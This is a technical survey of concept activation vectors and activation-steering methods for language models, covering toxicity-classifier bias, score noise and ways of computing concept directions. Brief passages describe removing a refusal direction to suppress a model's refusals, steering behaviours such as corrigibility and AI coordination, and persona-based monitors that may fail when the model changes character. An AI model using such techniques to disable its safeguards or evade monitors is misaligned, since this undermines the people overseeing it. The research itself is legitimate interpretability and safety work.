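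For the toxicity label, very negative words had a TCAV score of 0.87 and negative words 0.47. For insult, the scores were 0.92 and 0.77. Neutral, positive and very positive words scored 0 for both labels. This is roughly how a classifier should behave, and a second test gave a similar result. When the team added the sentences to random tweets, the predicted probability of toxicity rose by an average of 0.22 for very negative words, 0.12 for negative words and 0.01 or less for the others.

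The team then mixed very negative and very positive words into one concept. Adding sentences with these words to tweets raised the probability by 0.11, nearly as much as negative words did, but the TCAV score was 0.01. They conclude that the score, unlike the change in probability, can be used to tell whether the classifier has learned a coherent concept. A simpler explanation is that averaging "They are terrible" and "They are wonderful" into one vector partly cancels them out, whereas each sentence added to a tweet has its own effect on the probability.

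The results changed once the sentences named a group. The table gives the TCAV scores for the toxicity label.

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
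| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" thus pushes the classifier towards the toxic label, and for identity attack the scores for very positive words about Black, gay and Muslim people are 0.97 or higher. The classifier makes the opposite error for disabled people, hardly responding even to negative descriptions. Its developers had trained it specifically to reduce bias on sentences that mention identity groups. The researchers think these errors remain because such training compares outputs and doesn't ensure that the classifier uses the same evidence in the same way for every group. They suggest adding positive texts about the over-flagged groups, and very negative texts about disabled people,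 to the training data.

Commercial moderation services have a similar problem. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of five of them, including services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, using more than five million queries. The audit found that the services often rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and flag too many texts that oppose hate or reclaim slurs. In one test with 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic. Outsiders can't compute TCAV scores for these models because the companies don't publish their activations, so the auditors swapped the identity words in otherwise identical sentences and compared the outputs. Developers with full access to a classifier can run this check too. It complements a concept vector because it needs no assumption about how the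 network represents the group.

### How noisy the scores are

In the 2023 comparison, random concepts had average direction scores of 0.5 to 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, so most random vectors must have scored near 0 or near 1, as the vectors for implicit abuse did. A single vector with a direction score of 1 is therefore weak evidence. The results for Jigsaw and TweetEval are more convincing because every vector for the concept scored 1.

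Even that consistency may be weaker evidence than it seems. The concept vectors all come from sentences with the same form, so they point in similar directions, while each random vector comes from a different mixture of tweets. Sentences about the weather that all followed one pattern would probably also give consistent scores, which could be close to 1 by chance. A second coherent concept, such as the same groups with neutral adjectives, would be a stricter control than random tweets. The 2022 study had controls of this kind, but the 2023 comparison did not.

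The team advises using the scores only to compare classifiers, not to judge a single one. They also recommend limiting the comparison to concepts already known to matter for the label and to be over-represented in the training data. They add that a classifier can still have flaws even if it shows no over-reliance.

Later work explains why the noise is so large. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity at one input as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of examples used to compute the vector. The probability that the sensitivity comes out positive is then

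p = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ/σ is 0.1, p is 0.69 with 25 examples and 0.98 with 400, so more data settles the sign. If μ is 0, p stays at 0.5 however large N becomes. The vector itself grows steadier, but the sign of the sensitivity remains a coin toss. In the RoBERTa classifiers, whose gradient near the output hardly varies between inputs, the signs for all 2,000 tweets tend to flip together.

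Wenkmann and Garreau advise averaging several small runs, which cuts the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that each run then has fewer examples, which pulls the average towards 0.5. With μ/σ at 0.1 again, their formulas give a single run with 400 examples an expected score of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Splitting the examples into 16 runs of 25 lowers the standard deviation to 0.12, but it also lowers the expected score to 0.69. The score becomes only slightly more stable, and a concept with a definite positive influence now looks doubtful.

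One proposal is to use all the examples for one vector and replace the count of positive signs with a graded vote, Φ(S/τ), where S is the sensitivity at an input and τ is the standard deviation of S due to the choice of examples. When τ is 0.1, a sensitivity of 0.02 counts as 0.58 and one of 0.3 as 0.999, whereas the ordinary score counts both as 1. The graded vote measures how certain the sign is, not how strong the influence is, so a tiny sensitivity measured very precisely still counts as almost 1. It therefore cannot replace the magnitude score as a test of over-reliance.

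Changing how the vector is computed can also make TCAV scores more consistent across layers. Aslam and colleagues compared the scores at the last five layers of a RoBERTa toxicity classifier with those just before its output. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 1.000 at every layer for vectors computed from the difference of means, and between 0.44 and 0.70 for vectors from a support vector machine. But on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the support vector machine often gave higher agreement.

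If a concept's vector represents the wrong thing, making it steadier or using a graded vote does not correct the problem. Schnoor and colleagues tested their score on bird photographs, using the birds' attributes as concepts. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, but balancing the examples by species could change the reference scores considerably, because an attribute's vector partly represented the species that had it.

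A similar problem may explain why the two studies of the Civil Comments classifier disagree. In 2022, very negative words in "They are" sentences had a steady toxicity score of 0.87. In 2023, disgust words in the same pattern scored 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.37, and the team concluded that the classifier had not fully learned negative emotion as a coherent concept. The studies used different word lists, but also different vectors. The 2023 vectors separate short sentences with a fixed pattern from ordinary tweets, so they may represent the pattern as much as the emotion. Replacing the tweets with the same sentences containing neutral adjectives would remove the difference in pattern and show whether the classifier or the vector caused the low score.

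## From testing a concept to steering with it

Kim and colleagues used concept vectors to test networks, not to change their output. The sensitivity they compute measures how the output would change if an activation moved a tiny distance along the vector. Steering adds a sizeable multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text. The sensitivity can be used to predict the effect of steering as long as the step is small.

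### Sensitivity as a forecast

For a step ε that is small but not zero, the definition of sensitivity gives an approximation:

h(e + εv) − h(e) ≈ εS

Suppose the gradient of the score at some activation is (0.5, −0.2) and the concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is S = 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14. Steering with a strength of −2, away from the concept, should change the score by about −2 × 0.14 = −0.28.

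In a model that generates text, h could be the logit of one possible next token. Steering usually changes the activations of many tokens at once, and for small steps the effects of these changes add up. If the sensitivities to three tokens' activations are 0.14, 0.05 and −0.03, adding εv to all three changes h by about 0.16ε.

The formula also implies that very different vectors can push the output in the same direction. The vector (0.8, −0.6) is at a right angle to (0.6, 0.8), yet its sensitivity at the same activation is 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52, almost four times as large. Sensitivity depends on how well a vector lines up with the gradient. Training a linear probe doesn't use the gradient of the model's output, so the direction that best separates two groups of texts may not be a good one for steering.

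### Why the forecast fails for large steps

The sensitivity is the slope of the score at the starting point. The slope changes as the activation moves because the blocks above the chosen layer are nonlinear. Suppose the slope is 0.14 + 0.1t after a distance t along v. A step of ε then changes the score by exactly 0.14ε + 0.05ε², while the forecast from the sensitivity alone is 0.14ε. For ε = −0.1, the exact change is −0.0135, close to the forecast of −0.014. For ε = −2, it is −0.08 instead of −0.28. For ε = −4, it is +0.24, so doubling the step makes the score rise instead of fall. The RoBERTa classifiers of abusive text are an exception near the output, where their score is almost linear in the activation.

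Measurements on a chat model show the same problem. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed vectors for seven behaviours. They added or subtracted each vector while the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 answered 50 multiple-choice questions. If the approximation held, adding and subtracting would have equal and opposite effects. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, for four of the seven behaviours. Corrigibility is the willingness to let people change the model, and sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.

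| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the coordination vector has about eight times the effect of subtracting it. Some asymmetry is inevitable because a probability can't go above 1 or below 0, but this can't explain why sycophancy fell with both addition and subtraction. With 50 questions, a drop of 0.03 may be noise, though the forecast was a rise of about 0.07. Larger multipliers also reduced the quality of the model's open-ended answers, according to both GPT-4 and human readers.

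### Steering methods since 2023

Changing activations to control text predates the current methods. In 2020, the Plug and Play Language Model used the gradient of a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations during text generation. Later work used gradient descent to search for each steering vector separately. Methods from 2023 compute the vector directly from contrasting texts, without a search.

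Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, two of Kim's co-authors on TCAV, also worked on inference-time intervention, a steering method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make Meta's LLaMA model more truthful. A probe on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions itself, so the activations contained information that the answers did not reflect. The team trained a probe on each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each block), picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted their outputs towards "true" at every step of the answer.

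They also tested which direction works best. Their main measure multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not do well by always declining to comment. LLaMA scored 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with random directions. It scored 34.8% with the probe's weights as the direction, which is effectively a CAV, and 42.3% with the difference of means. As the steering strength increased, the score rose and then fell. For the difference of means, it peaked at 20 standard deviations of the activations along the direction, far outside their usual range.

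Activation addition needs much less data. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. They chose the layer and multiplier by grid search. With a vector for weddings, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it. When OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 45% to 56% but made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 9.4 to 21.0.

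A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended concept. Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition reduces the effect of these other differences by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. The method averages the differences between the paired activations at the answer letter and adds the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. When the team tested every layer, the effect was strongest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The vectors can also detect a behaviour. In an answer to someone who wanted to hack a friend's account, the activations at "I cannot help" pointed towards refusal, and those at the words describing the hack pointed away from it.

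Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out a broader framework in *Representation Engineering*, divided into reading and control. To read a concept such as truthfulness, they put texts into a template that asks how much of the concept is present and record the activations. They then subtract the activations in pairs and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. Finding the direction takes 5 to 128 examples and no labels, although the team uses some labels to choose the layer and the sign. For control, they add the vector, subtract it, or remove the part of each activation that lies along it. They found that steering was stronger when they ran each input under two opposing instructions and used the difference in activations as the vector. Because this takes extra computation for every input, they also trained small adapters (sets of additional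 weights) to produce the same shift. They warn that a direction that is good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal vector in each of 13 chat models. They subtracted a model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each template token after the user's message. They then used validation examples to choose one of the resulting vectors. Adding that vector made the model refuse, and removing it suppressed refusals.

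In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to character traits such as evil and sycophancy, under the name of persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapt the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The model answers the same questions under instructions that elicit the trait and instructions that suppress it. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short on either. They average the activations over the remaining answers' tokens and subtract one group from the other. The vector thus comes from text that the model wrote itself. To steer, they use

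e′ = e + c·μ·(v / ||v||)

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer. With c = 0.1, for example, the shift is a tenth as long as a typical activation. This makes strengths comparable between versions of a model whose activations differ in size.

With this method, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after only 0.22% of its initial training. The early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as sceptic and judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as contrastive activation addition did in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, despite having low cosine similarity to the contrastive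 activation addition vector. Both findings fit the point about gradients, since two very different vectors can each partly align with the gradient.

Meanwhile, other researchers began to steer with CAVs themselves. Xu and colleagues (2024) used them to study the safety mechanisms of language models. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then proposed a general method called GCAV. It prompts a model with about 100 contrasting pairs, trains a logistic regression probe at each layer, and adds or subtracts the probe's scaled weights. The steering strength depends on the probe's probability for each input.

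The table compares these methods with the original test.

| Method | Contrast data | How the direction is computed | Read or added | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV (Kim and colleagues) | Concept examples and random examples | Classifier's weights | Read, with the gradient of the output | Several tested | None |
| Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues) | True and false answers to questions | Difference of means | Added, after probes select the heads | 48 attention heads in various layers | Sweep, in standard deviations |
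| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | One pair of prompts | Difference between the two | Added | Grid search | Grid search |
| Representation engineering (Zou and colleagues) | Usually 5 to 128 examples | Principal component of paired differences | Both | One or several | Chosen by the user |
| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Hundreds of multiple-choice pairs | Average difference | Mostly added, also read | Sweep | Range that keeps the text readable |
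| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions | Difference of means | Added or removed | Validation examples | The full difference, added once |
| Persona vectors (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | The model's answers under opposite instructions | Difference of means | Both | Middle to late layer | Fixed fraction of the activation's length |
| GCAV (Zhang and colleagues) | About 100 pairs of prompts | Classifier's weights | Added or subtracted | By probe accuracy | Computed for each input |

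### Whether CAVs are representation engineering under an older name

The table is good evidence that they are. In every steering method, researchers collect contrasting texts, find a direction and shift activations along it. Zou and colleagues cite the TCAV paper among earlier work on concepts as directions, and list linear probes as one way to find a reading vector. Zhang and colleagues classify their method as activation engineering, Turner and colleagues' term for changing activations to control output.

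The main argument for treating CAV work as distinct is the sensitivity test. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reading a concept shows only a correlation. To show that the model depends on the concept, they recommend changing the activations, removing the concept, or removing and then restoring it, all of which require running the altered model and judging the results. A sensitivity measures the effect of an infinitely small change with one gradient computation, without generating any text. However, Zhang and colleagues don't use sensitivities when they steer. They choose layers by the probe's accuracy and the steering strength by the probe's probability, neither of which depends on the gradient of the model's output.

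Huang and Wang (2025) stress another advantage of CAV steering in *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors*, which applies the vectors to writing style and code generation as well as safety. They say that other methods change a single layer by an amount chosen by hand, whereas theirs changes every layer where the probe is accurate enough and computes the amount automatically. This overstates the difference in layers, since Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues had already changed several. Users of Huang and Wang's method must also still choose the probability that the probe should give after steering.

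Setting the strength for each input is useful because a fixed multiple of a vector shifts a mildly toxic text and a very toxic one equally far. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises the same objection to contrastive activation addition, which ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. Zou and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues remove the component along a direction, which also adapts to the input because the size of the change depends on the size of the component. A classifier lets the method leave an activation unchanged if the probe's probability is already beyond the target. Steering with a CAV is therefore a form of representation engineering with a more careful rule for strength. The sensitivity test is the more distinctive contribution, and it could help to choose a direction or layer before steering.

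### Sparse autoencoder features

All these methods start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns recurring directions, called features, from the activations without being given concepts. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set. Researchers then have to find out what each feature represents, and the concept they want may be missing or spread over several features.

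*SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features inside block 25 of Llama 3 8B and reserved one feature for a labelled concept such as toxicity. During training, they passed that feature's value through a sigmoid and compared the result with the label, so the feature amounts to a linear probe. Unlike CAV steering, which uses the same vector to detect a concept and to steer with it, the autoencoder detects the concept with one set of weights and adds it back with another. This matters because a direction that separates texts well is not always the best one to add.

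The labelled feature detected the concept much better than the features of an ordinary autoencoder did, and a decision tree needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach an F1 score of 0.9. Scaling the feature by −100 reduced toxicity by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts, with no significant effect on standard benchmarks. Larger scales pushed the text away from normal language, and steering with the ordinary autoencoder produced nonsense. The steering test compared the method with an unsteered model, so it can't establish whether the autoencoder steers better than a plain probe or difference of means.

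Autoencoders may be more useful for finding out what a concept direction contains. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differ, but steering with them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation, based on sparse autoencoders, is that refusals share a core of common features, while additional features for each kind shape how the model refuses. A difference of means combines the shared and additional features into one vector.

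### Monitoring and training with persona directions

Researchers have also recently used these directions to watch for changes in a model's character. In its research on the *assistant axis*, Anthropic reports that Assistant-like behaviour in several open-weight models (those whose parameters are public) corresponds to one direction in their activations, which is closely associated with helpful, professional characters. Researchers can monitor activity along this direction to look for cases where another character may have replaced the Assistant.

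Researchers have also used persona vectors during training, to track changes in a model as they fine-tune it and to filter out unsafe training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes another use, in which developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model. Training on flawed data would normally change the weights to produce the trait. If the vector already produces it, fine-tuning changes the weights less in that direction, and developers can remove the vector afterwards.

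Monitoring and steering both depend on a vector keeping its meaning in new situations, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* casts doubt on whether it does. Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model acts as its default assistant. The paper reports that vectors for the same traits, such as assertiveness, changed when they were extracted under prompts that gave the model other personas. The effects of steering and the performance of probes changed too. A monitor built on the default assistant may therefore work worst when the model has taken on a different character, which is when developers would most want a warning.

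## Computing a concept direction from a language model's activations

A concept direction can change with the model's persona, and it also depends on the texts that researchers contrast and the formula that turns the activations into a direction. Two sets of texts that seem to express the same concept can give quite different vectors, and so can two formulas applied to the same texts.

### From a contrast set to a tested direction

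Suppose an analyst wants a toxicity direction for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per activation. She starts with a contrast set, typically about 100 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt of each pair should bring out the concept and the other should not. For toxicity, Zhang and colleagues added prefixes that told the model to write toxic or non-toxic text. For topics and styles, they had no dataset, so they asked GPT-4o to write 100 prompts on a subject such as sports. Ideally, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the concept. If the toxic prompts are all about politics and the others are all about gardening, the direction will represent politics as much as toxicity.

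The analyst runs every prompt through the model and saves one activation per prompt in each block, which gives 200 activations per block and 6,400 in all. She usually takes the activation of the last token, which can reflect the whole prompt. In all three models that Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum over all tokens. The last token isn't always the best choice, though. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, got better vectors for attributes such as gender and religion by averaging over all tokens than by using a single marker token.

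She then fits a separate direction in each block and tests it on held-out prompts. The test is essential because a linear classifier can almost always separate 200 points perfectly in 4,096 dimensions, even with random labels. Both prompts in a pair should be on the same side of the split because they share most of their words.

A probe can still be accurate on new examples by detecting something other than the concept. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. Copying worked more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. They therefore shuffled the labels among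 activations at the same position and trained new probes. In a Llama model, these control probes reached an average AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real ones, so position explained little of the result. A similar control for a toxicity vector would test whether prompt length or prefix wording predicts the label.

Researchers can also check whether the direction stays the same when the texts change. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which covers 1,036 concept vectors, split the stories for each concept in half and computed a vector from each half. The angle between the two vectors indicates how much of the direction is noise. In all three models, the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times what this noise would explain.

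### Labelling by the prompt or by the answer

Chat models often decline requests for toxic text or answer them politely, so the analyst has to decide whether the labels should describe the prompt or the response. Zhang and colleagues tried both. In GCAV-Input, the label depends only on the prompt. In GCAV-Output, they keep a prompt only if the model's response matches what the prompt was meant to elicit, so the two groups of prompts differ in what the model wrote.

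If the activations are labelled by the prompt, the vector may represent "someone has asked for toxic text". Labelling them by the answer should give a vector closer to "the model is about to write toxic text", which is more useful for steering. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat's activations separate French questions from English ones well, but the model sometimes answers the French ones in English. A vector computed from prompt labels would therefore represent reading French, not writing it.

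Zhang and colleagues compared the two options by steering Llama 2 7B away from toxicity on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in their test set. Lower scores are better.

| Model | No steering | GCAV-Input | GCAV-Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Base version | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Labelling by the answer worked better on the chat model and worse on the base model, which has had no safety training. A base model tends to continue a toxic prompt with more toxic text, so filtering may correct few labels while discarding some examples. The two options did about equally well in both models on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. GCAV-Output did slightly better in both models on a separate task, which was to continue negative film reviews positively.

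Whether labels come from the prompt or the answer matters even more for refusals. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from requests labeled harmful or harmless. The alternative is to label each request by whether the model refuses it. To tell whether a vector represents harmfulness or refusal, researchers need requests that the two methods label differently, such as harmless ones that the model refuses.

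Some methods don't need labels. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) use probability-weighted examples to extract a gender direction, and report that the approach also works for racial bias.

### Four ways to compute the direction

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the concept examples at one layer, and μ₀ the average for the contrast examples. The simplest option is plain averaging, which Nejadgholi and colleagues used for abusive tweets:

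v = μ₁

The difference of means removes whatever the two groups share:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how much activations vary within each group:

v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here S is the within-class scatter, a table that records how much each number varies around its group's average and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines the resulting direction as the one that maximises the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within them. The last option is the CAV from a logistic regression probe, v = w / ||w||. Analysts usually scale the other three directions to length 1 as well.

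With 200 examples and 4,096 numbers, S has no inverse, so LDA needs a correction. Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to the diagonal of S before inverting it:

v = (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A very large λ swamps S, and the formula returns the difference of means. A smaller λ gives more weight to the variation within the groups. The two methods are thus the ends of a continuous range.

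Logistic regression can also give quite different vectors, depending on the data and on the penalty that keeps the weights small, even when two analysts both report "a logistic regression probe". If both groups follow normal distributions with the same scatter and there are plenty of examples, it finds the LDA direction. With few examples, the direction depends on the penalty. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the groups, which is the boundary a support vector machine is designed to find. With a very heavy penalty and groups of equal size, it approaches the difference of means.

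### An example in which the formulas diverge

Take a network with two numbers per activation. Toxic texts have an average activation of (3, 2) and other texts (2, 2), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The inverse of S is then

S⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying this by (1, 0) gives (2.78, −2.22), or (0.78, −0.62) after scaling to length 1. This is 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

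The table compares the formulas. The last column gives the share of texts each direction classifies correctly if the activations are normally distributed, the groups are equally large and the threshold lies halfway between them.

| Formula | Direction | Angle from the difference of means | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (0.83, 0.55) | 34° | 62% |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |
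| LDA with λ = 1 | (0.93, −0.37) | 22° | 76% |
| LDA | (0.78, −0.62) | 39° | 80% |

LDA uses the second number, even though its average is the same in both groups, because it is correlated with the first. Suppose the first number rises with both toxicity and emotional language, while the second rises with emotional language alone. A text with a high first number might be toxic or merely emotional, but if its second number is also high, emotion is the more likely explanation. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first removes much of the effect of emotional language. The distance between the groups stays at 1, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6.

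This makes LDA the best detector of the four, but it also makes its vector a misleading description of toxicity. Toxic texts do not have a lower second number than others, yet the vector has a large negative second entry to cancel noise.

A sensitivity test treats the LDA vector's second component as part of the concept. If the network's output score depends only on the second number, with gradient (0, 1) for every input, the score should not be sensitive to toxicity, because toxicity doesn't change the second number on average. The difference of means correctly gives (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0. The LDA vector gives −0.62 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0, and an analyst would conclude that toxicity consistently lowers the output score. Steering with the LDA vector also has the side effect of lowering the second number while raising the first, although the two normally rise together.

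Either direction can be converted into the other. Multiplying the classifier's weights by S undoes the cancelling. In the example, S multiplied by (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points in the same direction as the difference of means. Neuroimaging researchers worked this out for classifiers of brain activity. They call the weights a filter and the recovered direction a pattern.

### How far apart the directions are in practice

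In language models, the angle can be much larger than 39 degrees. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the vectors for 150 probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks at three layers in each of two models. The median cosine similarity between the probe's weights and the recovered pattern was 0.30 in the Llama model and 0.23 in a Qwen model, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the difference of means when the researchers refitted each probe on five different subsets of the questions. The two least similar versions of the weights had a median cosine of 0.82 in the Llama model and 0.84 in the Qwen model, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

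Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Near the best probe, the LDA direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. The better detector was not the best direction for steering.

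The directions don't always differ this much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the two directions, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups of activations overlapped more. According to the paper, overlap makes the classifier rotate its boundary to gain accuracy. The size of the regularization penalty may matter too, since a large one keeps logistic regression close to the difference of means. An analyst can check this for her own concept by computing both vectors and the angle between them.

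### Arbitrary TCAV scores

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined how this divergence affects concept tests. They used image classifiers, where they could insert a concept and so knew the right answer.

Their simplest test used points with two coordinates and a linear classifier with weights (1, −1). Some points in one class had a concept that shifted them along (1, 1). This direction is at a right angle to the weights, so the concept had no effect on the classifier's score and the correct sensitivity was 0. They then added noise along a line and rotated that line step by step. The sensitivity to the difference of means stayed at 0, while the sensitivity to a support vector machine's normal changed with the angle of the noise and could be positive or negative. Since the classifier is linear, the TCAV score would be 0 or 1 depending on noise unrelated to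 the concept.

They also trained larger networks on computer-generated pictures of birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a beak or a pair of wings, and all other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to rely on the defining part. In two of three networks, the difference of means gave these parts the correct TCAV scores, as far from 0.5 as possible. Scores from classifier normals were closer to 0.5 on average. For the wings in one network, noise in the classifier's vector outweighed the concept and made the sensitivity negative. In the third network, all the methods gave perfect scores.

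To measure how accurate the directions were, the researchers also added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of hands, and defined the true direction as the resulting change in the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's normal vector was, even though the normal vector separated the two groups better. This definition of the true direction favours the difference of means, because that vector estimates the average change. The bird experiment is stronger evidence because the way its classes were constructed determines the right answer.

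Differences in scale also make the difference of means and logistic regression diverge. If one entry of the activation becomes ten times as large, the same entry of the difference of means also becomes ten times as large. In logistic regression without a penalty, the corresponding weight becomes a tenth as large, since a smaller weight now has the same effect. Two vectors that both pointed along (1, 1) would then point along (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. Standardising the activations before fitting reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who train CAVs often skip this step. In their tests, the difference of means was closer to the true direction with or without standardising.

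They still consider classifier normals better for detecting whether a concept is present. There is a strong case for using the difference of means in a sensitivity test, because it is closer to the concept and gave much steadier TCAV scores in the RoBERTa experiments of Aslam and colleagues.

### Several contrast sets for French

Even with a fixed formula, the choice of texts can change the direction. In an experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, researchers trained linear classifiers on four contrast sets for the French language:

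- English questions and the same questions in French
- English questions and the same questions followed by a request to answer in French
- French questions and the same questions followed by a request to answer in English
- English questions with a request for French and French questions with a request for English

A fifth pair of unrelated datasets served as a baseline. All the classifiers were accurate on new examples, and for the first set, accuracy was above 98% at every layer except the earliest.

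The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the classifiers' weights. The vector from the first set was quite different from those of the second and third, which were fairly similar to each other. The baseline's similarity to all three was close to 0. The first set contrasts the languages of the questions, while the second and third both contrast a plain question with one that carries an instruction about the answer. The classifiers probably picked up this difference, which is not apparent from the word "French".

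Vectors from the first and second sets could each make the model answer English questions at least partly in French, and could also push it back towards English. Vectors with similar steering effects may still represent different things, and high accuracy doesn't help to choose between them. To find out what a vector represents, an analyst has to compare it with vectors from other contrast sets for the same concept.

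### Mixed-in concepts, layers and datasets

The simplest cause of a misleading direction is two concepts occurring together. Nicolson and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of simple shapes and controlled which properties went together. In one version, the only red shapes were triangles, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar. The TCAV score for "red" was then high for the class "striped triangles", even though the classifier correctly recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and probably didn't use colour. A language model's toxicity vector would have the same problem if its examples were mostly about one group of people. A vector can also contain the absence of other concepts. The vector for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue and not green".

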